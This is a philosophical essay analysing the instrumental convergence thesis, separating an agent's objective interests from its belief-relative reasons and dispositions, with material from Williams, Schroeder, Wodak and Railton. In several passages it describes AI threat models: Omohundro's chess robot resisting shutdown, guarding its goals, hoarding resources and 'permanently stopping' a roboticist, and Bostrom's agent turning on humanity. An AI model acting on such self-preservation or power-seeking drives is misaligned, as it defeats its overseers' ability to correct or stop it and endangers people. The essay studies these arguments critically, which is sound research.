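# Instrumental convergence and the objective interests of goal-directed agents

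## The instrumental convergence thesis and the question it leaves open

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue many of the same means. For example, money and accurate information would help both someone who wants to build a hospital and someone who wants to own every stamp ever printed. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in light of its goals, such as a person, a company, or possibly a computer program. Most recent writing on the claim concerns artificial agents, because anyone who accepts it can predict some of what a machine will pursue while knowing almost nothing about its ultimate goals. But the claim applies to agents in general, and philosophers used versions of it long before anyone applied it to machines.

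### Goals, chances and plans

A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because that helps to achieve a final goal. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives an everyday example. A shopper wants chocolate from a supermarket a mile away and needs to drive there, so the shopper pockets the car keys. Having the keys is an instrumental goal. Chocolate is the final goal, since the chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, the shopper no longer has a reason to take the keys.

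The *environment* is the set of facts that determine how likely each outcome is, given what an agent does. For the shopper, these include facts about the road, the car and the shelves. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Between the earthquake and the bulletin, the shopper's credence that the shop has chocolate may still be 0.9, even though the shelves are already bare.

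A *utility function* represents an agent's final goals by giving each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose the shopper's utility function gives 10 to getting chocolate, 0 to an evening at home without it, and −2 to a wasted drive. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With a credence of 0.9 in finding chocolate, driving has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8, against 0 for staying in, so a shopper who maximises expected utility drives. But the probability supplied by the environment is 0, which gives driving an expected utility of −2 and makes staying in the better choice. The results differ only because the first calculation uses the shopper's credence and the second uses the environment's probability.

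Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains that an agent unsure what its actions will bring about needs numerical utilities, not just a ranking of outcomes. If a wasted drive lowers the shopper's utility by 2, the trip is worth making whenever the probability of chocolate is above one in six. If it lowers it by 40, the probability has to be above four in five, even though the shopper still ranks the three outcomes in the same order.

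A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it may face, such as "turn on the radio before leaving; stay in if the news is bad; otherwise drive". Decision theory studies choice in these terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, some philosophers think decision theory includes, or even is, a theory of how to choose means to one's ends.

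### From basic drives to the convergence thesis

Much of the current discussion goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that a machine with a harmless goal can still be harmful. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, applies the argument to a robot whose only goal is chess. The robot has reason to improve its own software, because a better algorithm would help it in every later game. But self-modification is also risky, since a change that subtly altered the robot's goals would, judged by its current goals, spoil its whole future. The robot therefore has reason to work out what its goals are and write them down explicitly.

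Omohundro then brings in the expected utility theorem from economics. As he states it, any agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, for some utility function and some subjective probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence). Otherwise, others can take its resources without giving it anything it values in return. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend its money travelling in circles. He then derives the remaining drives. The robot will guard its utility function, because it would play less chess if it came to care about something else. It will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will also gather space, time, matter and free energy, because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

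The appeal to exploitation is the weakest part of this argument. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) pointed out that an agent loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers or if it refuses all bets. This objection doesn't affect the case for staying switched on, which requires only that the agent has a goal and that being off would hinder it. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas an action can be widely useful without anyone having an urge to do it, as with filing a tax return.

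His own paper gave the idea its standard form, as the second of two theses. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and an agent could have a great deal of it and care only about the number of grains of sand on Boracay. He draws support from Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire, though he thinks the thesis can stand without Hume. It would hold, for example, if a strong enough standing desire could override any beliefs that motivate by themselves. He admits marginal exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

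Orthogonality matters more to whether convergence is interesting than to whether it is true. If every highly intelligent agent ended up with the same benevolent goals, resources could still be useful for all other goals, but no such agent would have those goals and nobody would have cause to worry. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, counts orthogonality among the theory's two cornerstones. The challenges he examines include moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts, which a clever enough agent might discover and act on) and the messiness of human motivation. Orthogonality is also only a thesis about what is possible. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, remarks that a machine trained by people for some task may well be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives, but sets this worry aside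 for the sake of argument.

Bostrom lists five goals on which he expects agents to converge, with conditions on each. *Self-preservation* is useful because an agent with a goal for the future can usually help achieve it later if the agent still exists. For software that can copy itself, though, the survival of one particular body may matter little. *Goal-content integrity* means keeping one's final goals unchanged. This is useful because an agent will keep working toward its present goals only if it still has them. But an agent may benefit from changing a goal if others can inspect its goals and will deal only with a partner that values keeping promises for its own sake. *Cognitive enhancement* improves decisions, but an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Such needs can also lapse, as in Bostrom's example of the sea squirt, whose larva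 swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

*Technological perfection*, the search for more efficient ways of turning inputs into valued outputs, is worthwhile only if the gains outweigh the resources spent on development. What counts as an improvement also depends on the agent's goals, so the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons. *Resource acquisition* applies most widely. Even an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could use unlimited resources to keep checking that there are 32, provided it has nothing better to do with them. But a latecomer whose rivals already hold everything may have nothing left to acquire. Many of these conditions are facts about the agent's situation, such as whether it has advisers or rivals and how many resources the alternatives require.

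Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* collects several older, more benign ideas related to this one. On a common reading of Kant's argument for a duty of beneficence, people have limited bodies and minds and will sometimes need help whatever their aims, so everyone has an instrumental reason to want a world in which people are disposed to help one another. Rawls's *primary goods* are things that a rational and reasonable person would want whatever their conception of a good life. He uses them to work out which principles of justice people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society or particular aims. Korsgaard argues that every rational agent, whatever its goals, has reason to value its own capacity to have goals, and she uses this to argue that being an agent at all commits one to morality.

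Sharadin calls these uses optimistic because the shared reasons favour things that most people approve of, whereas Bostrom's favour hoarding and self-defence. The arguments have the same form: each philosopher draws a conclusion about what agents have reason to do while assuming very little about what they want, so the conclusion must depend on something besides the content of their goals. Kant's plainly depends on the fact that humans need help, since beings who never needed it would lack the reason he identifies.

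### The inference inside the definition

Bostrom's one-sentence statement of the convergence thesis contains an argument. He calls certain instrumental values convergent if attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different final goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these values. Gallow separates these two claims, as does Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which names them. *Goal Realization* is the claim that there are things whose attainment would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue such things.

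Goal Realization could be true even if Goal Pursuit is false. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve various ends, but the time it would take and the risk of failure mean that trying to become one isn't worthwhile. Thorstad would find the money from a bank robbery useful, but he doesn't plan to rob a bank because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* adds that a means must be better than the alternatives, not just useful. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but that is no reason to expect anyone to buy it when a $400 ticket would also get them there.

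Costs, competing goals and better alternatives are familiar obstacles to the inference. Belief is another, and it is easier to miss because Bostrom's wording of Goal Realization does not mention it. On the natural reading, whether something would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal depends on the goal and the state of the world. In Sharadin's example of an instrumental reason, a person who wants to stay dry has no such reason to put up an umbrella that is full of holes, whether or not the person has noticed them.

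Goal Pursuit is a prediction about how an agent will act, and that depends on what the agent believes. Suppose the chess robot's owner has secretly decided to unplug it tonight. Blocking the socket would improve the robot's prospects of winning more games, but it has no evidence of the plan, so it does nothing, however well it reasons. Now suppose that nobody means to unplug the robot, but a misleading message makes it think this is likely. It may then spend the night guarding the socket for no gain.

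Bostrom does connect the two claims. He says a more intelligent agent "is more likely to recognize the true instrumental reasons for its ...". This implies that the reasons exist before the agent recognises them, since it may fail to recognise them. He again distinguishes having a reason from recognising it when he warns that convergent reasons, "even if they apply to and are recognized by a particular agent", do not make its behaviour easy to predict. And when he describes an agent turning on humanity, the turn depends on what the agent *expects*. It turns when it expects more decimals of pi from a world without people than from continued cooperation.

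Intelligence helps an agent recognize useful means to some extent. Skill at prediction helps it learn about its circumstances, and if a means is useful almost everywhere, the agent is likely to find evidence of this sooner or later. But reasoning skill does not by itself supply the evidence, and Bostrom claims only that recognition increases with intelligence, other things being equal. His claim is therefore compatible with a brilliant agent knowing very little about its circumstances.

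A defender might reply that "chances" already means the agent's own probabilities. That would shorten the step to Goal Pursuit, but Goal Realization would no longer be a claim about what is in fact useful, and it would be hard to see what made the agent's reasons "true". Other writers do not settle the matter. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) derives what a chess player should do from a goal and the fact that being off means playing no chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), however, the robot acquires the subgoal of permanently stopping the roboticist if it *believes* that he will keep trying to unplug it.

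Arbital's semi-formal test uses a third set of probabilities. A class of strategies passes if, given "our beliefs" about which policies lead to which outcomes, at least 90% of a large stock of simple, computable utility functions seem to have their best findable policies within that class. "Our beliefs" are those of whoever is claiming convergence. Thorstad observes that several recent authors define convergence as Goal Realization alone, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise begins from goals that are useful for achieving a very wide range of further goals. This simplifies the definition and leaves the whole question of belief to the argument from usefulness to behaviour.

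### What remains to be settled

*Instrumental pressure* is a loose term for the pull that a useful means has on an agent. Arbital's *Instrumental pressure* explains it with an agent that values each paperclip at 1 unit of utility, could make 1,000 paperclips out of a human body, and loses 1,000,000 units for killing a human. The killing has a net value of −999,000, so the agent refrains. The 1,000 units still count in favour, however, and the agent would have reason to get the paperclips without the killing if it found a way. An agent can therefore be under pressure to do something without doing it. Arbital's definition requires a utility function and a causal model, which raises the question of whose model to use. If an agent is mistaken about what causes what, the pressure calculated from its own model differs from the pressure calculated from the real causal relations, as the shopper's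 two sums did. The term thus conflates what would in fact serve an agent, what it should do if its beliefs were true, and what it is likely to do.

Does instrumental pressure depend on an agent's goals and the facts of its environment, or on its goals and its beliefs? If the facts can determine it, an agent may have an interest in something it has never heard of. We would then need to explain how an agent can have an interest it doesn't know about, and whether that interest can affect what the agent does. Omohundro and Bostrom argue for convergence mostly from examples, and later writers have tried to do better with theorems about agents facing precisely specified environments or choices. It is still disputed whether these formal accounts support convergence and, if so, whether they support Goal Realization or Goal Pursuit.

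## Interests, reasons and dispositions

A simple case separates the three meanings of "instrumental pressure". A robot at a junction can turn left to reach a single room, or turn right and follow a corridor to three rooms, of which it may enter whichever it likes best. Its final goal is to be in a room it values, and it assigns each of the four rooms a utility between 0 and 1. Only the robot knows these utilities. To an outsider, each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and learning one reveals nothing about the others. The corridor is in fact open, but the robot has a credence *q* that it is blocked. If it turned right and found the corridor blocked, it would be unable to go back and would end up with a utility of 0.

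### What would serve the robot, what it should do, and what it will do

An agent's *objective interest* is what would serve its final goals in its actual environment, whether or not the agent believes it would. At the junction, the robot has an objective interest in turning right if its favourite room on the right has a higher utility than the room on the left. Suppose it values the room on the left at 0.5 and those on the right at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. Since the corridor is open, turning right would get it 0.8 instead of 0.5, whatever the credence *q*.

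A *belief-relative reason* concerns what the agent should do to serve its goals if its beliefs were true. This needs adapting for an agent that is unsure, because a robot with a credence of 0.6 that the corridor is blocked has no definite belief to treat as true. We can calculate expected utilities from its credences, as with the shopper. Turning right then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.32, which is less than the 0.5 from turning left. So the robot has a belief-relative reason to turn left, although turning right is in its interest. It would have a belief-relative reason to turn right if *q*, its credence that the corridor is blocked, were below 0.375.

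A *disposition* is what the agent is in fact likely to do. It usually follows the agent's belief-relative reasons, but it may not if, for example, the robot makes an arithmetic mistake or its steering is jammed.

Suppose we want to predict how often a robot will turn right, but we don't know its utilities. We can easily work out which turn is more likely to be in its interest. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the right, so turning right serves 3/4 of the robot's possible goals better than turning left.

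To work out its behaviour, let *L* be the utility of the left-hand room and *M* the highest utility on the right. A robot that does what its credences recommend turns right when *L* is less than (1 − *q*)*M*. Because *L* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that it falls below a given number in that range is simply that number. For a given *M*, then, the robot turns right with probability (1 − *q*)*M*, and what remains is to average over *M*. All three right-hand utilities fall below a value *m* with probability *m*³, so *M* has the probability density 3*m*², and its average is the integral of 3*m*³ from 0 to 1, which is 3/4. Therefore

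P(robot turns right) = (3/4)(1 − *q*).

| Credence *q* that the corridor is blocked | Share of goals that turning right would serve better | Probability that the robot turns right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The middle column stays the same, but the robot's behaviour reverses. Someone who knew only the floor plan would predict a right turn, and when *q* is 0.6 that prediction would be wrong seven times in ten. For 45% of possible goals, the robot has an interest in turning right but turns left.

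### Three convergence theses

Each of these notions gives a different version of the convergence thesis. *Convergence of interests* is the claim that, for most final goals, the same means would in fact serve the goal better than the alternatives. *Convergence of belief-relative reasons* is the claim that, for most final goals, agents with those goals have reason, given their credences, to pursue the same means. *Convergence of dispositions* is the claim that agents with most final goals are likely to pursue the same means. At the junction with *q* at 0.6, turning right is convergent as an interest, but not as a belief-relative reason or a disposition.

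Goal Realization, on its natural reading, is about interests, and Goal Pursuit is about dispositions. Gallow comes closest to the version about belief-relative reasons, since he asks what it would be instrumentally rational for an imagined superintelligent agent, Sia, to pursue given her own probabilities. He also warns that the common phrase "will be incentivised" blurs the difference between what would be valuable for such an agent to have and what would be rational for her to pursue. In his billionaire example, the two differ because of the sacrifice and risk involved. In the junction example, the robot's mistaken credence is enough to make them differ.

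To get from convergence of interests to convergence of belief-relative reasons, we need the further premise that the agents' credences are accurate enough about the facts that make the means useful. They don't have to be perfect, since most robots still turn right as long as *q* is below 1/3. But if the credences are inaccurate enough, making the means more widely useful does little to compensate. With *n* rooms on the right instead of three, turning right serves *n*/(*n* + 1) of goals, and the same derivation gives a probability of (1 − *q*) × *n*/(*n* + 1) that the robot turns right. With a million rooms, turning right serves almost every possible goal, but a robot that thinks the corridor is more likely blocked than open will still turn left more often than not.

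Inferring dispositions from belief-relative reasons requires the further premise that agents work out what their credences recommend and then do it. Suppose a robot with *q* = 0 chooses right with probability 0.75 but takes the opposite turning one time in five. It goes right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, so some convergence of behaviour remains. There is no such convergence if its steering is jammed to the left.

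The implications fail in the other direction too. Suppose the corridor is blocked but every robot is certain it is open. Three-quarters of them will turn right, although turning left would be better for all of them. So seeing agents with many different goals act the same way is not enough to show that the action is in their interest.

### Petrol taken for gin

So far, the claim that the robot has an interest it doesn't believe in rests on a definition. Philosophers have argued about whether such an interest can be a genuine reason for an agent. *Internal and external reasons* (Williams, 1981) gives a standard case. A man wants a gin and tonic. He believes the liquid in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Does he have a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it?

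Williams concludes that the man has no reason to drink the petrol, because a desire gives someone no reason for an act if the belief that the act will satisfy the desire is false. It would be very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has one. Williams also sees a case for the opposite answer. If the man does drink it, we can explain why by citing what he wanted and believed, and the explanation has the same form as it would if the liquid were gin. The man is still acting rationally relative to his false belief. Williams also accepts that someone can have a reason to do something without knowing it, because he is ignorant of a fact that would move him if he learned it.

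This view makes reasons depend on what the agent cares about but not on what it currently believes. Williams calls a reason *internal* if it depends on something in the agent's motivations, which may include loyalties and projects as well as desires. Someone who needs medicine might not care about staying healthy. If this indifference doesn't come from a false belief, and sound deliberation wouldn't remove it, Williams concludes that the person has no internal reason to take the medicine. Similarly, staying undamaged is in the robot's interest only if it helps the robot reach a room it values. The teaching handout *Naturalism and realism* (2026) outlines Railton's theory of objective interests, which starts from a related contrast between what someone desires and what is desirable for them.

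The argument that interests do not depend on beliefs can be set out as follows.

1. An agent has an interest in an act if the act would in fact serve its final goals better than the alternatives.
2. Whether an act would do this depends on the goals and on what would follow from the act in the agent's environment.
3. An agent's opinion about what would follow from an act does not change what would follow from it.
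4. So two agents with the same goals in the same environment have the same interests, whatever they believe.

Since the opening premise works as a definition, the question is whether an interest defined this way plays any of the roles we expect a reason to play. The way we give advice suggests that it does. *Can Objectivists Account for Subjective Reasons?* (Wodak 2017) gives an example in which a blue pill would cure Anna's disease, but she believes that only the red pill would. Someone who knew all the facts would advise her to take the blue pill, since what we should advise depends on the facts. That person would still have no grounds to criticise her for taking the red one, because whether we may criticise her depends on what she believes.

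The blog post *reasons and misinformation* (2006) adds an argument from inquiry. If a large rock is about to hit the back of your head, you have a reason to move even though you haven't seen it. We investigate our circumstances partly to find out what we have reason to do, and the post argues that this would be redundant if our reasons were limited to what we already believed. The argument is not conclusive, because someone who thinks reasons depend on beliefs can say that inquiry is worthwhile given the agent's current beliefs, since the agent expects to choose better once it knows more. But "choose better" here means getting more of what the agent wants, and that depends on the rock as well as on the agent's beliefs about it.

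It is hard to deny the premise that whether an act serves a goal depends on the goal and the environment, although philosophers disagree about what it takes for an act to *promote* a goal (help achieve it). The premise about opinions needs more care, because beliefs have effects. A placebo may work only for a patient who expects it to. Similarly, suppose the robot would misread the signs on the right-hand doors and end up in one of the three rooms at random. Turning right would then serve only half of possible goals better than turning left, because a room picked at random is as likely to be worse than the left-hand room as better. In both examples, the belief matters because it helps cause the outcome. The conclusion still holds if "the same environment" includes the effects of the agents' beliefs. Believing that an act is useful can make it useful only through such effects.

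### The reply that only beliefs can move an agent

The opposing argument starts from the premise that people act for reasons, so a reason must be capable of explaining an action. Williams himself insists on this, and holds that only something that motivates the agent to perform an intentional action can explain it. The reply extends his requirement to facts the agent doesn't know.

1. If a fact is a reason for an agent to act, it must be able to explain the agent's acting that way.
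2. Only something that motivates an agent can explain its intentional actions.
3. A fact about which the agent has no belief cannot motivate it.
4. So such a fact is not a reason for the agent.

Williams doesn't draw this conclusion. He argues against *external* reasons, which are supposed to apply to people whatever their motivations. In his example, taken from a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that even if the family were right, the reason could not by itself explain anything Owen did. It seems that Owen would also have to believe he had that reason. But if he came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, he would have a new motivation, and Williams sees no way for him to reach it by rational deliberation from the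 motivations he started with.

The robot needs no new motivation to turn right, because it already wants to reach a good room. If the best room is there, a photograph of the open corridor would be enough to make it turn. So the open corridor *could* explain its turning right, in the sense that it would if the robot knew about it. The reply rules out unknown facts only if a reason must be able to explain what the agent does given its present beliefs. That assumes that reasons depend on present beliefs, which was the point in dispute. Interpretations of Williams's demand for explanation differ, and *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* argues that philosophers have widely misunderstood his argument.

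Williams does require that an unknown fact bear fairly closely and immediately on the agent's actions to give it a reason. Otherwise, he thinks, we would say only that the agent *would* have a reason if it knew the fact. The corridor a few metres away passes this test easily. A mineral deposit that nobody will discover for a thousand years probably fails it, even if mining it would serve almost any goal. Objective interest as defined above has no such limit, so some convergent interests may not be reasons in Williams's sense.

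A related argument concerns what an agent *ought* to do. *Perspectivists* hold that this depends on the agent's epistemic position, roughly what it knows and has evidence for, whereas their opponents hold that it depends on the facts, whatever the agent's epistemic position. In *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, Way and Whiting examine the argument for perspectivism that an "ought" must be able to guide action. Its crucial premise is that you ought to do something only if you are able to do it for the reasons that make it what you ought to do. They show that this premise can be read in different ways, and that on one reading it gives perspectivism no support. Like "able to explain" in the argument above, "able to do it" may or may not cover cases where the agent would have to learn something first.

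The reply is much stronger as a claim about dispositions. The open corridor has no influence on a robot that can't see it and has no other evidence of it. Learning or selection might fit an agent's habits to facts it has no beliefs about, but those facts would then affect its behavior through its past rather than its present deliberation.

### Whether one kind of reason explains the other

Philosophers usually call reasons that depend on the facts *objective* and reasons that depend on the agent's beliefs *subjective*. Both are narrower than the notions defined above, since a reason is a single consideration that others may outweigh, while an interest in turning right means that turning right is better on balance.

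On one view, a subjective reason is just an objective reason the agent knows about. Schroeder (2007), in *Having reasons*, calls this the Factoring Account and illustrates its appeal with an example. Ronnie and Freddie both love dancing, and there will be dancing at a party tonight, but only Freddie knows this. The dancing is a reason for both of them to go, but only Freddie can go *because* of it, and we can fault only Freddie for staying home. He seems to have the same reason as Ronnie, plus knowledge of it.

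The account fails when an agent acts on a false belief. In Schroeder's version of the petrol case, a party guest called Bernie asks for a gin and tonic and his hostess hands him petrol. If Bernie takes a sip, he does so for a reason. The Factoring Account therefore requires an objective reason for him to sip that he also has in the way Freddie has his. The fact that Bernie *believes* the glass contains gin wouldn't appear on a well-informed adviser's list of points in favour of sipping. Bernie can also act on this belief without being aware that he has it, whereas Freddie needs to be aware of the dancing. The belief itself, as opposed to the fact that he has it, raises the same difficulties. The remaining candidate is *that the glass contains gin*. Bernie does stand to this as Freddie stands to the dancing, but it is false, so it can't be an objective reason for anything. Schroeder concludes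 that there are two separate relations and that an agent can stand in either without the other.

Because the Factoring Account is false, agents can converge on belief-relative reasons that reflect no real interest, as the robots do when they head for a blocked corridor they believe is open. If the account were true, every belief-relative reason would reflect a real interest, and ignorance could only leave agents unaware of interests they have.

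Even if objective and subjective reasons are distinct relations, one may explain the other. Schroeder (2007) preferred to start from objective reasons, so that an agent has a subjective reason when it believes something that would be an objective reason if it were true. The reverse approach defines objective reasons as the subjective reasons an agent would have if it believed the truth. This has trouble with goals that require ignorance. Suppose the robot wants to be surprised by what it finds, and one of the rooms on the right would surprise it. It has an objective reason to turn right, but if it knew what was in the room, it would not be surprised and would not have that reason.

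According to Wodak, perhaps the most popular view is objectivism, which explains subjective reasons by objective ones. On this view, a belief gives someone a subjective reason if what she believes would be an objective reason if it were true. Wodak argues that this fails for agents who are unsure. In his example, Carla will die painlessly unless she takes a purple pill. She has a credence of 0.5 that the pill will cure her and 0.5 that it will kill her painfully, and in fact it will kill her. She surely has some subjective reason to take it, but she has no objective reason. "The pill will cure me" would be an objective reason if it were true, but she doesn't believe it. She does believe "there is a 0.5 chance that it will cure me", but if that describes her uncertainty, it is already true, so objectivism implies that she has an objective reason to take a lethal pill.

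The robot at the junction is in Carla's position whenever *q* lies strictly between 0 and 1. If we treat its credences as the environment's chances, we can work out which turning they support, but not why that support gives the robot a reason, which is what Wodak wants objectivists to explain. Whiting (2014), in *Keep Things in Perspective*, raises a different objection. Subjective reasons settle what it is rational to do, but a prominent account of them makes this depend on matters outside the agent's perspective.

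Wodak (2019), in *An Objectivist's Guide to Subjective Reasons*, adds that many objectivist definitions connect the two kinds of reason too easily. "Jade" covers two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Defining nephrite as "the mineral people believe to be jadeite" would not make the minerals alike. Wodak argues that defining subjective reasons as what agents believe to be objective reasons likewise fails to show that subjective reasons really count in favour of anything. He proposes explaining them through objective reasons for *belief* instead. Finlay (2012), in *Explaining Reasons*, rejects the idea that the word "reason" has several meanings and offers a single account of its different ordinary uses. Even if he is right about the word, Ronnie and Freddie still differ in what we can expect them to do.

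By the time of *Getting Perspective on Objective Reasons* (Schroeder, 2018), Schroeder thought the best option was probably a view he finds in Jonathan Dancy's work, on which a single relation underlies both objective and subjective reasons. A consideration that stands in this relation to an act is an objective reason if it is true and a subjective reason if the agent believes it. Schroeder also argues that objective reasons are less objective than philosophers have assumed, and asks what evidence anyone had for that assumption. If he is right, it is less clear that an objective interest always gives an agent a reason. The interest itself is unaffected, because taking an open corridor to a room worth 0.8 would still get the robot more of what it values than going to the room on the left.

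## Objective interests and how an agent can fail to know them

The robot at the junction has a number for every room and lacks only one fact, whether a corridor is open. People are harder cases. A traveller may feel ill without knowing why, and someone who has never tasted pineapple may not know whether they would like it. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) gave a detailed account of how such people can have interests they don't recognise. He wanted to show that moral facts are natural facts that help to explain what people do, but his account of interests doesn't depend on this, and he thinks even a complete moral sceptic could accept it.

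### What a fully informed self would advise

Railton starts with a person's *subjective interests*, which are the person's wants, conscious or unconscious. He compares wanting something to finding sugar sweet. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about the person, the sugar and the circumstances. Railton calls these facts the *reduction basis* of the sweetness, and he thinks every want has one too. But wants are a poor guide to what is desirable for someone, because people often want things they would wish they had never sought if they knew more about them.

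To correct for this, Railton takes a person, A, and imagines an idealised version, A+. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in reasoning about means to ends. We then ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. This can differ from what A+ wants for itself. For example, A+ has no use for more information because its knowledge is already complete, but it may well want A to have more.

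Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick but also dehydrated, which travellers often can't detect from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would worsen his stomach trouble and dehydration, whereas plenty of clear fluids would soon help. Lonnie-Plus knows all this, as well as how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear fluids and what would happen if Lonnie went without them. So Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, or at least to act as if he did.

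Railton holds that Lonnie has this interest because of its reduction basis, which includes his dehydration, his tastes, his ability to acquire new tastes, and the effects of the drinks he can get, and not because Lonnie-Plus wants things on his behalf. He compares this to radioactive decay. Suppose the laws of physics give a uranium sample a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. Someone who knew the laws and the initial conditions would have a credence of 0.2 that it will. The chance explains the credence, not the other way around. In the same way, Lonnie's interest explains what Lonnie-Plus would want for him.

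So Lonnie can have the interest even if nobody knows about it. His wants and choices can still affect his interests, as they can affect his weight or income, but only through what they bring about.

### How an unnoticed interest can explain behaviour

Railton thinks we are entitled to believe in facts of this kind only if they help to explain our experience. They must hold whether or not we believe in them, and we must be able to interact with them in ways that shape what we think and do. He introduces a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same state as Lonnie but wants clear fluids. Tad drinks some and perks up, while Lonnie drinks milk and stays listless. Both men acted on their wants, and Tad did better because his wants matched his interests. We could not give the same explanation by citing the men's beliefs about their interests, because Lonnie would still feel worse after drinking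 milk even if he were fully convinced that he needed it.

This explains how the travellers feel afterwards, and Railton proposes a *wants/interests mechanism* to explain how their behaviour changes. Through trial and error, people tend to keep the wants whose satisfaction leaves them feeling better. After the milk, Lonnie feels worse and still longs for something familiar. He sees a sign for 7-Up, buys a bottle, then another, and takes more back to his hotel. The next morning he feels much better. The next time he falls ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up or, failing that, a local lime soda or mineral water. After several trips, he has come to want clear fluids when he feels this way and to avoid milk.

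Lonnie need never learn that he was dehydrated. He might think there is something special about lime. His need for fluids explains his new want because it determined which drinks made him feel better, and he came to associate those drinks with recovery. This is compatible with the point that a fact can't motivate someone who has no belief about it, since he bought the first bottle because it was familiar, not because he was dehydrated.

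Railton argues for the mechanism mostly on evolutionary grounds. Humans act on wants more than on instincts, so they would not have lasted long if experience never brought their wants closer to their needs. He concedes that this argument has a "breezy plausibility" and that the mechanism is unreliable. A person's wants may differ from their interests to any degree, and many people live normal lives without ever recognising some of their most basic interests. Culture can pass on what earlier generations learned, but it can also instil wants that harm those who have them.

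The mechanism should work best when neglecting an interest soon feels bad. A student who plans to be a mathematician may take courses in mathematics and philosophy and come to prefer philosophy, which suits him better, but this feedback is slower and less direct than a stomach ache. Railton also predicts, with qualifications, that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, get better at it with experience, and agree most about matters where they are most alike and where trial and error works well. He doesn't claim to have confirmed these predictions. His examples show that an unrecognised interest can change behaviour, but not how often this happens.

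### Objections to the idealised self

Railton's theory is one of several *full-information theories*, which define what is good for a person as what the person would want if fully informed. Loeb (1995) attributes their appeal to two intuitions, which are roughly that what is good for you should be able to motivate you, and that you may need better information to find out what it is. Loeb argues that no single theory can adequately accommodate both. For example, if information changes what someone cares about, the supposed good may motivate only the informed version of that person and not the actual one.

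In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) answers David Enoch's challenge to explain why we should consult a person's informed wants instead of their actual ones. Enoch compares this to changing a watch's battery before relying on it, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. But if what is good for someone does depend on what they want, Enoch sees no reason to improve their wants before consulting them. Sobel replies that uninformed wants are often aimed at something that doesn't exist. A woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines and not the one she would get. If she were fully informed, her want would be a response to the real marriage.

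Railton might add that the facts in the reduction basis already give A the interest, and that A+'s wants only reveal it. But he would then need to explain why those facts amount to an interest, if not because of the wants they would produce in A+.

It is also unclear whether anyone could have all the information at once, a problem that Sobel says he, Rosati, Loeb and David Velleman all raised. Sobel's example was first kisses. To compare every first kiss you might have, you would need to know what each would be like for someone who had never been kissed, but after experiencing several you could no longer experience another that way. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines the common thought that we could evaluate our options well if we had enough information about them at the same time.

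One reply to Sobel's argument, from the online discussion *Against utilitarianism*, is that some lives are incomparable. If some well-informed versions of you would recommend one life and others would recommend another, neither life is better for you. Railton similarly allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing. He also suggests that we could work out what A+ would want by changing A's beliefs a little at a time, since we often know how a small change in belief would affect someone's desires. This works only if the order of the changes makes no difference, which Railton admits is "a big 'if'". If someone would become a monk after hearing about a monastery and then a jazz club, but a musician after hearing about them in the other order, full information alone does not determine what that person would want.

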